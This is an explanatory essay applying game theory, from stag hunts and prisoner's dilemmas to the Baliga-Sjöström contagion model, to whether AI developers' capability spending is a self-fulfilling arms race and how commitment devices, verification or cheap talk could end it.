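# Commitment devices against self-fulfilling arms races among AI developers

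## What makes an arms race self-fulfilling?

An arms race is self-fulfilling when each side invests because it expects the other to, which makes both expectations true. This can happen even if neither side wants the race. Scholars of war developed the idea for armies and navies, and economists now apply it to the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. In such a race, part of a company's spending on capability is defensive investment, which it makes to avoid falling behind a rival and would not make if it were sure the rival would refrain.

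The heads of two leading AI developers described something close to this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In a joint session with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, Hassabis answered "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei also wished for more time. When the moderator remarked that Anthropic could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology, and that an enforceable deal in which "they slow down and we slow down" would be very difficult to reach.

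In the World Economic Forum transcript, "they" clearly meant China more than Google. Amodei went on to say that without chip sales to China, the contest would be between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who could surely work it out. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with the same exchange, but there the remark seems to be about rival firms. By September 2026, Amodei had publicly urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A small model is the easiest way to see why rivals might keep racing anyway.

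### A game with two developers

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, the actions open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for a player. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) sets up such a game for two countries that must decide whether to arm, and the same setup fits two AI developers.

Suppose two developers must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a much larger system. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs 4. A developer that builds alone gains 0.5 from its lead, for a net payoff of −3.5. A developer that holds back while its rival builds loses 10. If both build, neither gains a lead and each loses 4. These figures are illustrative (Baliga and Sjöström use letters instead of numbers), but they are enough for the argument.

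| One developer's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −10 |
| It builds | −3.5 | −4 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what it believes the others will do. If a developer expects its rival to hold back, its best response is to hold back too, which yields 0 instead of −3.5. If it expects its rival to build, its best response is to build, which yields −4 instead of −10. An equilibrium is a set of actions in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing course alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither developer randomizes: both hold back, or both build. Each developer is better off by 4 when both hold back, but if both are building, neither can reach that outcome alone, because a developer that stopped while its rival continued would drop from −4 to −10.

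Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that one developer assigns to its rival building. Holding back has an expected value of −10*p*, and building has an expected value of −4*p* − 3.5(1 − *p*), or −3.5 − 0.5*p*. Building is better when 9.5*p* is greater than 3.5, so when *p* is above about 37%.

That threshold is well under one half. A developer that sees a 40% chance of its rival building thinks the rival will probably hold back, but builds anyway because it would lose so much if it held back and the rival built. If both developers think this way, both build, and each can point to the other's new system as proof that it was right to worry. If each had put the chance at 25%, with the same companies, technology and payoffs, neither would have built, and that outcome would have supported their lower estimates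 just as well.

The threshold falls as the loss from falling behind grows. If that loss is 20 instead of 10, a developer builds once it sees an 18% chance that its rival will. If the loss is only 5, the chance has to reach 78%. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) points out that bank runs have a similar structure, since a depositor who doesn't need cash still withdraws it when they believe other depositors are about to do the same.

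Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Similarly, each AI developer does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

If the lead is worth 5 instead of 0.5, a developer that builds alone finishes at +1. Building is then the best response whether the rival holds back (1 against 0) or builds (−4 against −10), so a developer's choice no longer depends on what it expects its rival to do. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to build and end at −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built.

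The two games are hard to tell apart from outside. In both, two developers race and sincerely regret it, and each would truthfully say that it favours a pause if everyone joins in, because 0 is better than −4. The answer Hassabis gave in Davos therefore fits either game. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, while Fudenberg and Koh took the same remarks to suggest that the firms would slow down if their rivals did. Telling the games apart requires knowing whether a developer would keep racing after its rivals had stopped. A developer that would is a dominant type, meaning a player that races whatever its rival does. Whether the leading AI companies are of that type is an empirical question, and each of them may be unsure about the others.

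Which remedies could work depends on what makes the race self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a developer that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same, so credible reassurance is enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer would still build, because it could win unopposed, so a remedy has to change what it gains from building.

The game may also change as the technology advances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, going further raises the risk of a disaster that wipes out every firm's profits. While that risk is low relative to the profits from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Two companies could therefore start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and end up in something like a stag hunt, even if only their assessment of the danger changes.

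### From burglars to battleships

The idea that conflict can be self-fulfilling is much older than the mathematical models of it. Baliga and Sjöström trace it to Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, in which envoys from Corcyra persuade Athens to side with them by arguing that war with Sparta is coming anyway, and war followed.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gave the idea its modern form. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, with each side's fear feeding the other's, even if both sides were rational. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, in which Schelling (1980) pictures a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to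 leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other might, and the other might because he suspects that fear.

In Schelling's formal model, much of the problem comes from false alarms, which leave each side afraid of an attack that nobody intended. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) observe that talking cannot fix a faulty warning system. It can help more when each side is unsure what the other wants.

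In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) applied the argument to arms policy and discussed the stag hunt alongside the prisoner's dilemma. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy also threatened any country with a coast, trade or colonies. The counterpart in AI would be a developer that buys computing power only to keep up with its rivals, and so gives them reason to buy more.

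Jervis ranked the outcomes of the stag hunt in the same order as the numbers above: joint restraint is best, followed by arming alone, arming together, and being unarmed against an armed rival. A British army memorandum of 1903 shows how officials can overlook the best outcome. It discussed whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. It considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built and cancelled each other out, but, as Jervis noticed, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. It recommended building.

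Jervis thought that misunderstanding contributed a good deal to such races, above all leaders' failure to see how their own arms looked to the other side. Baliga and Sjöström argued in 2004 that this explanation is incomplete, because if everyone knows that the game is a stag hunt, it is unclear why rational players could not simply refrain from arming. They instead emphasized each side's uncertainty about whether the other is a dominant type, one that would arm whatever its rival did. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies, since better understanding does little to reassure a player whose doubts about its rival are reasonable.

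### Complements and substitutes

In the stag hunt, building loses a developer 3.5 if its rival holds back and gains it 6 if its rival builds. Economists call such actions strategic complements, meaning that when one side does more, the other wants to do more too. Strategic substitutes have the opposite effect.

The developers' decisions to build become strategic substitutes if a joint race is bad enough. If the prisoner's dilemma is changed so that each developer loses 12 instead of 4 when both rush, a developer whose rival is certain to build does better to hold back and lose 10. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers steer at each other and the one who swerves loses. In its stable outcomes, one developer builds and the other gives way.

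| One developer's payoff | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | −3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both build | −4 | −4 | −12 |
| Only its rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Gain from building if rival holds back | −3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from building if rival builds | 6 | 6 | −2 |

An arms race is self-fulfilling only if building leaves a developer worse off than holding back when its rival holds back, but better off when its rival builds. It isn't enough for the actions to be complements, meaning that a rival's building increases the gain from building, because this is also true in the prisoner's dilemma.

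The distinction matters because good advice for one game can be harmful in another. In the stag hunt, a developer benefits from convincing its rival that it will hold back. In chicken, Jervis explains, a player tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other backs down, and a visible promise of restraint invites the rival to take advantage. The effect of uncertainty also differs. Baliga and Sjöström point out that uncertainty breeds fear and conflict when actions are complements, but can keep the peace when they are substitutes, by restraining greed.

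### Payoffs, knowledge and expectations

A remedy for a self-fulfilling race can work on what the players gain, on what they know, or on what they expect.

A commitment device changes what a player stands to gain by removing some of its later options or penalizing them, which makes its promise believable. Suppose one developer signs a contract under which it forfeits 7 if it builds. Holding back is now its best action whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, a rival that can see the contract will hold back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival will build and gain 1, while the committed developer loses 10. To prevent this, the penalty has to apply to both developers. A forfeit of 2 each is enough to make building alone unprofitable (1 − 2 = −1), though building is still the best reply to a rival that builds. The penalty thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with two equilibria,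 in which each developer's best action again depends on what it expects the other to do.

Making it less painful to come last can also change the payoffs. Jervis gives the example of a 1970s plan to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He assumed that each would stay if most of the others stayed, but that in an exodus everyone would want to leave early because late leavers would get less. A guarantee for those who leave could therefore persuade people to stay. Jervis also noted that commitment between states is limited because leaders cannot bind their successors.

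Verification lets a developer learn whether a rival is holding back, but it doesn't change the payoffs. In the stag hunt, a developer that can watch its rival stop no longer has to guess at *p*. Jervis thought inspection useful where each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, but warned that even a perfect inspection system cannot rule out a later change of intention. He also recommended splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check on the other along the way and loses little if the other cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone would only confirm that a developer can race ahead while its rival holds back. It becomes useful there as part of a conditional commitment, a binding promise to hold back if, and only if, named others do, because someone has to check whether they are holding back.

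Developers can try to change each other's expectations through cheap talk, which means messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. This might be enough in the stag hunt, since the race would end if an announcement lowered each developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will build from 40% to 30%. But a developer benefits from its rival's restraint whatever it plans to do itself. If it holds back, the rival's restraint spares it a loss of 10, and if it secretly builds, it is still better off by 0.5. Both kinds of developer therefore have reason to announce restraint, so the announcement carries no information. Robert Aumann raised this difficulty for stag hunts in 1990. Baliga and Sjöström showed in 2004 that talk can overcome it when developers that would build whatever their rival did are rare enough, though talk achieves nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma.

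## Are AI developers in such a race, or would each race whatever the others did?

Researchers have modelled the contest to build very powerful AI both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. In most of these models, whoever builds first wins a prize, and a dangerous system harms everyone. The models differ in how large the prize is compared with the harm, and in whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer when the other side carries on. Most of the players are countries, usually the United States and China, so the results may not apply to companies.

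### How the danger decides the game

A small model shows what the answer depends on. Two developers each either build a powerful system or hold back. If neither builds, both get 0. If at least one builds, the first system finished is either safe or catastrophic. If it is safe, its developer gets *W* and the other gets −1. If it is catastrophic, each gets −*D*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Here *p* is the chance that the first system is catastrophic, and no longer the chance that the rival builds.

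A developer that builds while its rival holds back expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. If it held back too, it would get 0. Building alone is therefore better than holding back only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If the rival will build a system anyway, the probability of catastrophe is *p* whether or not the developer joins in. Joining in is always better, because it raises the developer's chance of finishing first from zero to one half without adding to the danger.

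The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. If winning has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −9, the threshold is 10%.

| One developer's payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 12% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.50 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.08 | −1.80 |
| Only its rival builds | −1.40 | −1.96 | −2.60 |
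| Confidence in the rival's restraint that it needs before holding back | No level is enough | 81% | 44% |

When the danger is 12%, a developer loses 0.20 by building if its rival holds back, and gains 0.88 by building if its rival builds. It should hold back only if the chance that its rival will hold back too is above 0.88/(0.88 + 0.20), or 81%. So the race doesn't end when the danger passes the 10% threshold. Just above it, a developer would need to be almost certain that its rival would hold back, and the required certainty falls only as the danger grows.

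How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the threshold. If second place means a loss of 3 instead of 1, the game still becomes a stag hunt at 10%, but at 12% a developer needs 90% confidence instead of 81%. Fear of a hostile winner therefore can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though it makes reassurance harder. If second place is mild, there may be no dilemma. With a loss of only 0.5 and *p* below about 2.7%, both developers would rather race than have everyone stop.

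The threshold also depends heavily on whose losses *D* includes. For humanity as a whole, 9 may be far too low. But a company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its future business. If that is worth about as much as the prize, *D* is about 1 and the threshold rises to about 50%. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make that narrow assumption and find a similar pattern. Low risk leads only to racing, moderate risk allows either outcome, and high risk rules racing out.

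### Why the published models disagree

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the thinking people do. In the paper's model, a country's security equals its AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a rivalry coefficient. An extra unit of capability adds one unit of security whatever the rival does, so racing is always the better choice. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI companies.

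Their security formula has no term for catastrophe. In the small model, this means setting *D* to 0, which puts the threshold at 100%. They defend the omission by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while the danger from badly controlled AI lies in the future. This assumes the answer to the question in dispute, though it may describe how some governments think. The formula alone also doesn't produce a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries add one unit of capability, each one's security changes by 1 − ψ, so both gain when ψ is below 1. At those values, the race is harmful only if one counts the loss of safety separately, and a country that counted it might not want to race.

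Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They write about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks, and call the game a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their model, states care above all about survival, so they value winning mainly as protection. *W* and the threshold are therefore both close to 0, and almost any danger is enough to make the game a stag hunt.

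One of their examples shows purely defensive investment. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5% and everything else stayed the same, it would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman argue against people who favour a race because they expect ASI to bring a decisive military advantage. They say the prospect of such an advantage would give rivals reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The advantage would also require an abrupt leap in capability, which makes losing control more likely, and whoever controlled the system could override democracy at home. This argument is stronger for countries than for companies, because concentrated power endangers a democracy but may appeal to the people who expect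 to hold it.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about how much trust a state needs. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, and 2 for a lone racer against 0 for its rival. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will. They add that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, but that isn't always true. In the small model at *p* = 20%, raising the loss from coming second from 1 to 3 widens the gap from 1.8 to 2.6 but also raises the required confidence from 44% to 62%.

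*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, allows for both games despite its title. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

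Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of finishing first by 0.5 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than the cost *c*, and otherwise a coordination game with the same structure as a stag hunt. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, it is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is less than 2. Holding back is a milder step here than in the other models, because AGI arrives regardless and the countries choose only how carefully to approach it. The model also assumes that both countries see the costs and benefits in the same way, which the report lists as a limitation.

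A later part of the RAND report, which may matter more for companies, spreads the game over many rounds, with returns along the way. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and *c* exceeds the expected gain from finishing first by 1. With a single round, this would be a stag hunt. With many rounds, a player would still accelerate against a slow rival if that earned it more than about 0.11 extra per round, since on average it would collect the extra for nine rounds before AGI arrived. AI companies sell access to their systems while they develop better ones, and better systems bring in more customers. A company could therefore keep racing for ordinary revenue even if it thought finishing first wasn't worth the risk.

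*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes a different assumption. In its model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes no such risk and, although it slows down, can still finish first. Pausing therefore makes everyone somewhat safer even when the rival races, because the state that pauses might win. The danger now affects which choice is better, and if it is large enough, pausing can be best whatever the rival does.

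They measure the cost of losing control of ASI against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. In one case, two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what building ASI requires. The formulas in their appendix then give a race if the cost is below about 1.6, a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and a pause by both states if it is higher. Doubling the uncertainty lowers those limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide who wins.

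When one state is ahead, another outcome is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. Once the cost passes about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those values reassurance is useless, because the leader would pause without it and the laggard would race anyway.

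Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly see the danger as large, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. This is good evidence of concern, but their model depends on whether the concern outweighs the prize. Abraham and colleagues note that the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership in AI.

### When developers judge the danger differently

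Developers may disagree about *p*, as experts do. Roussel and colleagues cite figures from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and a large share of the field falls on each side of it.

Suppose one developer puts *p* at 20% and its rival puts it at 5%. The rival is then a dominant type. The first developer would rather that nobody built, but if it knows what its rival believes, its best response is to build too, so the more optimistic developer decides the outcome for both. If the first developer isn't sure what its rival believes, it builds when it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that the rival is that optimistic. If the first developer put *p* at 12% instead of 20%, that threshold would fall to 19%.

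A developer may also think its own system would be safer than its rival's. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the resulting extra incentive to go first a "saviour premium", and sees this belief in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. Whether a developer would build alone depends only on how risky it thinks its own system is. If two developers each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 20%, both would race whatever the other did. If each put its own risk at 12% instead, they would be in a stag hunt, but each would need 86% confidence in the other's restraint to hold back, up from 81%.

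The analysis so far assumes that only the first system finished could cause a catastrophe. If the loser also finishes an equally dangerous system, joining a race adds to the danger. At *p* = 12%, two such systems carry a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe. A developer whose rival builds then gets −2.03 by building and −1.96 by holding back, so restraint is best whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, this holds for any *p* above about 11%, but the threshold rises to 25% if second place is worth −3.

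In a milder version, the second system is half as likely to cause a catastrophe as the first. The game at 12% is then still a stag hunt, but the confidence a developer needs to hold back falls from 81% to 67%. Most of these models cover only the first system, so they may make restraint look harder than it is. This depends on whether the winner could prevent the loser from finishing, as advocates of racing tend to assume it could.

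### Racing at a loss

Tan concludes that rational players may race even when they expect to lose by it. In Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI pays an investment cost and wins a prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both players suffer a catastrophe. Suppose the investment costs 10, the prize is worth 25, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The first player to deploy expects 20 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for the investment, for a total of −10. The other player expects −20, so deploying first is still better than coming second.

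Going first is better by 10, so each player tries to. If the catastrophe brings a loss of 200, the figures become −30 and −40, and going first is still better by 10. The size of the loss doesn't affect the choice between going first and second, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. Players want to go first once the prize exceeds 12.5, but doing so has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A larger loss widens this region, whose upper end rises to 62.5 when the loss is 200.

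Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. But Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. If that outcome is worth 0 and each player has an even chance of going first in a joint rush, then a player in the suicide region gets −10 for deploying alone, an expected −15 in a rush, and −20 for being left behind. Each player therefore does better to wait if its rival waits and to rush if its rival rushes. This is a stag hunt, so believable reassurance could end a race inside the suicide region.

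Tan anticipates part of this objection, writing that the RAND model describes players before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival accelerates by default. But that is an assumption about what players expect. Tan also accepts that a player that was sure its rival could not deploy would step back, at least until the rival came close. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model to many players and finds that direct cooperation between pairs of them is unprofitable, but this result also concerns players who are already racing.

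A better argument for Tan's conclusion is that a pause may only postpone the rush. Suppose both players wait until the prize has grown to 37.5, and then both try to deploy. Each can expect −10, the same as from deploying first at 25, so each has reason to move a little before the other, and the pause fails. In Tan's model, however, systems become safer with time. If the wait raises the chance of a safe system from 80% to 95%, each player can expect about +8 from the later rush, and waiting is better. A voluntary pause can therefore work inside the suicide region if each side believes the other will keep to it and the technology becomes safer in the meantime. It can't work above the region, where a player gains by deploying even if its rival never does.

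### Is the spending defensive?

The models show what would make AI investment defensive, but they don't establish whether current investment is defensive. One way to investigate this is to look at what the money buys. Jervis asked whether states can distinguish weapons used for protection from weapons used for attack. If they can, a state can arm itself without alarming its neighbours. Otherwise, as Abraham and colleagues summarize the point, uncertainty pushes every side to escalate.

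Most AI spending fails this test. A data centre built to avoid falling behind looks the same as one built to pull ahead, and can be used for either. In *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*, an opinion column that favours the spending, Heffernan reassures investors that a company can move servers and power connections between research, cloud customers and new products. That flexibility also makes it hard for a rival to know what the servers and connections are for.

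Katzke and Futerman agree that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable. But they think an ASI project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, unless developers learn to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. The size of these data centres would help a rival detect such a project, but wouldn't show whether the developer wanted to win or was afraid of losing.

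Another source of evidence is what the people who approve the spending say. According to Heffernan, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the same argument in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). By that November, Fitch (2025) was calling the idea a truism of the industry in *It really is possible to spend too much on AI*.

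Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects different reasons from other executives. Amodei said in December 2025 that competition among companies, and with authoritarian adversaries, created "a lot of pressure to push things". Andy Jassy of Amazon said in April 2026 that he expected the investment to earn good returns. Altman said that OpenAI would be able to make very profitable use of all the computing power it planned to build, and that he worried about the world's plans rather than his own.

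Amodei's remark comes closest to describing defensive investment, since he attributes the pressure to rivals. Jassy's and Altman's remarks describe investment that would pay for itself. Pichai's and Zuckerberg's fit either account, because even a company with no competitors could think that building too little was worse than building too much, if it expected enormous demand. None of these executives said whether they would spend less if they were sure their rivals would too.

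Executives' public statements about the race are weak evidence of their motives, because executives must justify very large costs to shareholders, and one who wants to keep racing may find it convenient to blame competitors. The statements can still affect the race. If a company promises to err on the side of building too much, its rivals have good reason to expect it to build, whatever its motives.

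The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, suggest motives are mixed. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Heffernan, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its cloud revenue also doubled, to $30.7 billion, and customers had signed contracts for a further $561 billion. Much of the investment therefore serves existing demand, and Alphabet would presumably want that business even if its rivals stopped developing stronger systems. But the spending exceeded the cash its business brought in for the second quarter in a row.

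Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory, was among the executives who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. On 28 October, Alphabet said that its investment would rise significantly again in 2027. A company that would race whatever its rivals did would behave this way, but so would a company in a stag hunt that doubted its rivals would slow down. Alphabet's response to a visible cutback by a major competitor would be better evidence of which kind of company it is.

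## How can a small fear of one aggressive rival make every developer race?

A developer cannot see what its rival would do if it stopped, so it has to allow for some chance that the rival is a dominant type. In the stag hunt described at the start, where building costs 4, a developer builds only if it sees more than a 37% chance that its rival will. A 6% chance of facing a dominant type is far too low to make it build. But rivals that are not dominant types have the same worry, and some of them would build at a lower perceived chance. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström proved that these worries can reinforce each other until every developer builds, even if dominant types are very rare.

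### A game with private costs

Their model has the same structure as that stag hunt, with letters in place of numbers. Building lowers a developer's payoff by *c*. A developer that builds alone also gains μ from its lead, and one that holds back while its rival builds loses *d*.

| One developer's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −*d* |
| It builds | μ − *c* | −*c* |

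Each developer now knows only its own cost. It knows how likely its rival is to have a high or a low cost, but it can't infer anything more about the rival's cost from its own. Besides money, Baliga and Sjöström include in this cost whatever makes a leader reluctant or eager to arm, such as prestige, an important constituency, or other goals that the money could serve. An AI developer's cost could also include the harm it thinks a stronger system might do. An eager developer is one with a low cost.

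Let *p* again be the chance that the rival builds. Building has an expected value of (1 − *p*)μ − *c*, and holding back has an expected value of −*pd*. A developer therefore builds if

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*.

If *c* is below μ, the developer does better by building even when *p* is zero, so it is a dominant type. Every other developer would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. Baliga and Sjöström also assume that every cost is below *d*, so any developer will build if it is sure that its rival will. All developers, including the dominant types, would rather neither built than both did.

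The model is about cases in which μ is small. If μ were 5 and costs ranged evenly from 0 to 8, more than 60% of developers would be dominant types, and explaining the race would not require a theory of fear.

### How the fear spreads

Suppose that μ is 0.5, *d* is 10, and every cost between 0 and 8 is equally likely. Dominant types are those with a cost below 0.5, so each developer believes there is about a 6% chance that its one rival is a dominant type.

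Since a dominant type always builds, every developer knows its rival will build with at least 6% probability. At that probability, building is the better choice for any developer with a cost up to 1.09. Developers with costs between 0.5 and 1.09 therefore build too, which raises the probability to 14%, and so on.

| Round | Least chance that the rival builds | Building pays at any cost up to | Share that builds |
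|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.09 | 14% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.80 | 22% |
| 4 | 22% | 2.64 | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.63 | 45% |
| 6 | 45% | 4.81 | 60% |
| 7 | 60% | 6.21 | 78% |
| 8 | 78% | 7.88 | 98% |
| 9 | 98% | 9.86 | Everyone |

A developer with a cost of 4 starts to build in the sixth round, even though the chance that its rival is a dominant type is still only 6%. It builds because a rival with a cost of 3 would build, and that rival would build because others with costs nearer 2 would.

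Making dominant types rarer lengthens the process but doesn't stop it. If μ is 0.01 instead of 0.5, only 1 developer in 800 is a dominant type, but everyone still builds after 24 rounds. Restraint by everyone is an equilibrium only if μ is exactly zero.

The rounds are steps of reasoning that each developer can work through before anyone builds anything. This requires the strong assumption that both developers are rational, that each knows the other is, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. If developers followed the reasoning for only three rounds and otherwise held back, 22% of them would build.

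### Why only the race is left

Whether the contagion reaches everyone depends on how the possible costs are distributed. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a developer's cost is *c* or less. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that *F*(*c*)*d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*. In other words, whatever a developer's cost of building, the chance that its rival's cost is no higher, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, must be at least as large as that cost. In the example, *F*(*c*) is *c*/8, so *F*(*c*)*d* is 1.25*c* and the condition holds.

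The proof works by supposing that some developers hold back and showing that this leads to a contradiction.

1. If building pays for a developer with some cost, it pays even more for one with a lower cost. So in any equilibrium, each side has a cutoff, and it builds if its cost is below that cutoff.
2. Suppose that both sides have the same cutoff *k*, somewhere below the highest possible cost. A developer whose cost is exactly *k* must be indifferent between building and holding back. Its rival builds with probability *F*(*k*), so *k* must equal (1 − *F*(*k*))μ + *F*(*k*)*d*.
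3. But the multiplier condition makes *F*(*k*)*d* at least *k*, and (1 − *F*(*k*))μ is greater than zero. The sum is therefore greater than *k*. The developer is not indifferent after all, because it strictly prefers to build.
4. If the two sides have different cutoffs, consider the side with the lower one. Its rival is even more likely to build than in step 2, so the same contradiction follows.
5. If one side always builds, the other does too, because every cost is below *d*. So the only equilibrium is the one in which both sides build whatever their costs.

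The condition is also necessary in the sense that, if it fails at even one cost level, there is an equilibrium in which some developers hold back, provided μ is small enough.

### What stops the contagion

Suppose *F*(*c*) is (*c*/8)³. Costs still run from 0 to 8, but low costs are now rare, and half of all developers have a cost above 6.3. Dominant types make up 1 developer in 4,096. Fear of them raises the highest cost at which building is worthwhile from 0.5 to about 0.502. That adds almost no developers, so the contagion stops with about 1 developer in 4,000 building.

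Breaking the multiplier condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Everyone building is still an equilibrium, because a developer that is sure its rival will build does best to build too. If developers all start out thinking a rival is more than about 69% likely to build, the same round-by-round reasoning raises that estimate to 100%, while if they all start below 69%, it lowers the estimate to 1 in 4,000.

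The contagion is easiest to stop at the start, when it depends on developers that are almost dominant types. Suppose that, in the example with evenly distributed costs, new evidence of danger adds 1 to the cost of every developer except the dominant types, leaving nobody with a cost between 0.5 and 1.5. Fear of dominant types justifies building only up to a cost of 1.09, so only the 6% who would have built anyway do so. Baliga and Sjöström's theorem about cheap talk, which a later section explains, relies on messages that create a similar gap.

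Average reluctance matters less than how uncertain developers are about each other. Suppose that 99% of developers have costs between 3.5 and 4.5, and the other 1% have costs anywhere from 0 to 8. The average cost is still 4, as with the even distribution, but the contagion stops at about 1 developer in 1,600. Baliga and Sjöström accordingly say that the race is inevitable only if there is enough uncertainty about the size of the payoffs, even when everyone is fairly sure the game is a stag hunt. They contrast their result with a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, in which a state is either greedy or seeks only security. With no types in between, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

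The doubt also has to be mutual. Suppose everyone knows that one developer's cost is 4, while its rival's cost is private and could be anywhere from 0 to 8. The first developer sees a 6% chance that its rival is a dominant type, which isn't enough to make it build. The rival can work this out, so it also holds back unless it is a dominant type. This equilibrium exists whenever the known cost is above 1.09, which is true of 86% of developers. The first developer still faces a 6% chance of being left behind, and both building is still another equilibrium, but the race is no longer inevitable even though only one developer has revealed its cost.

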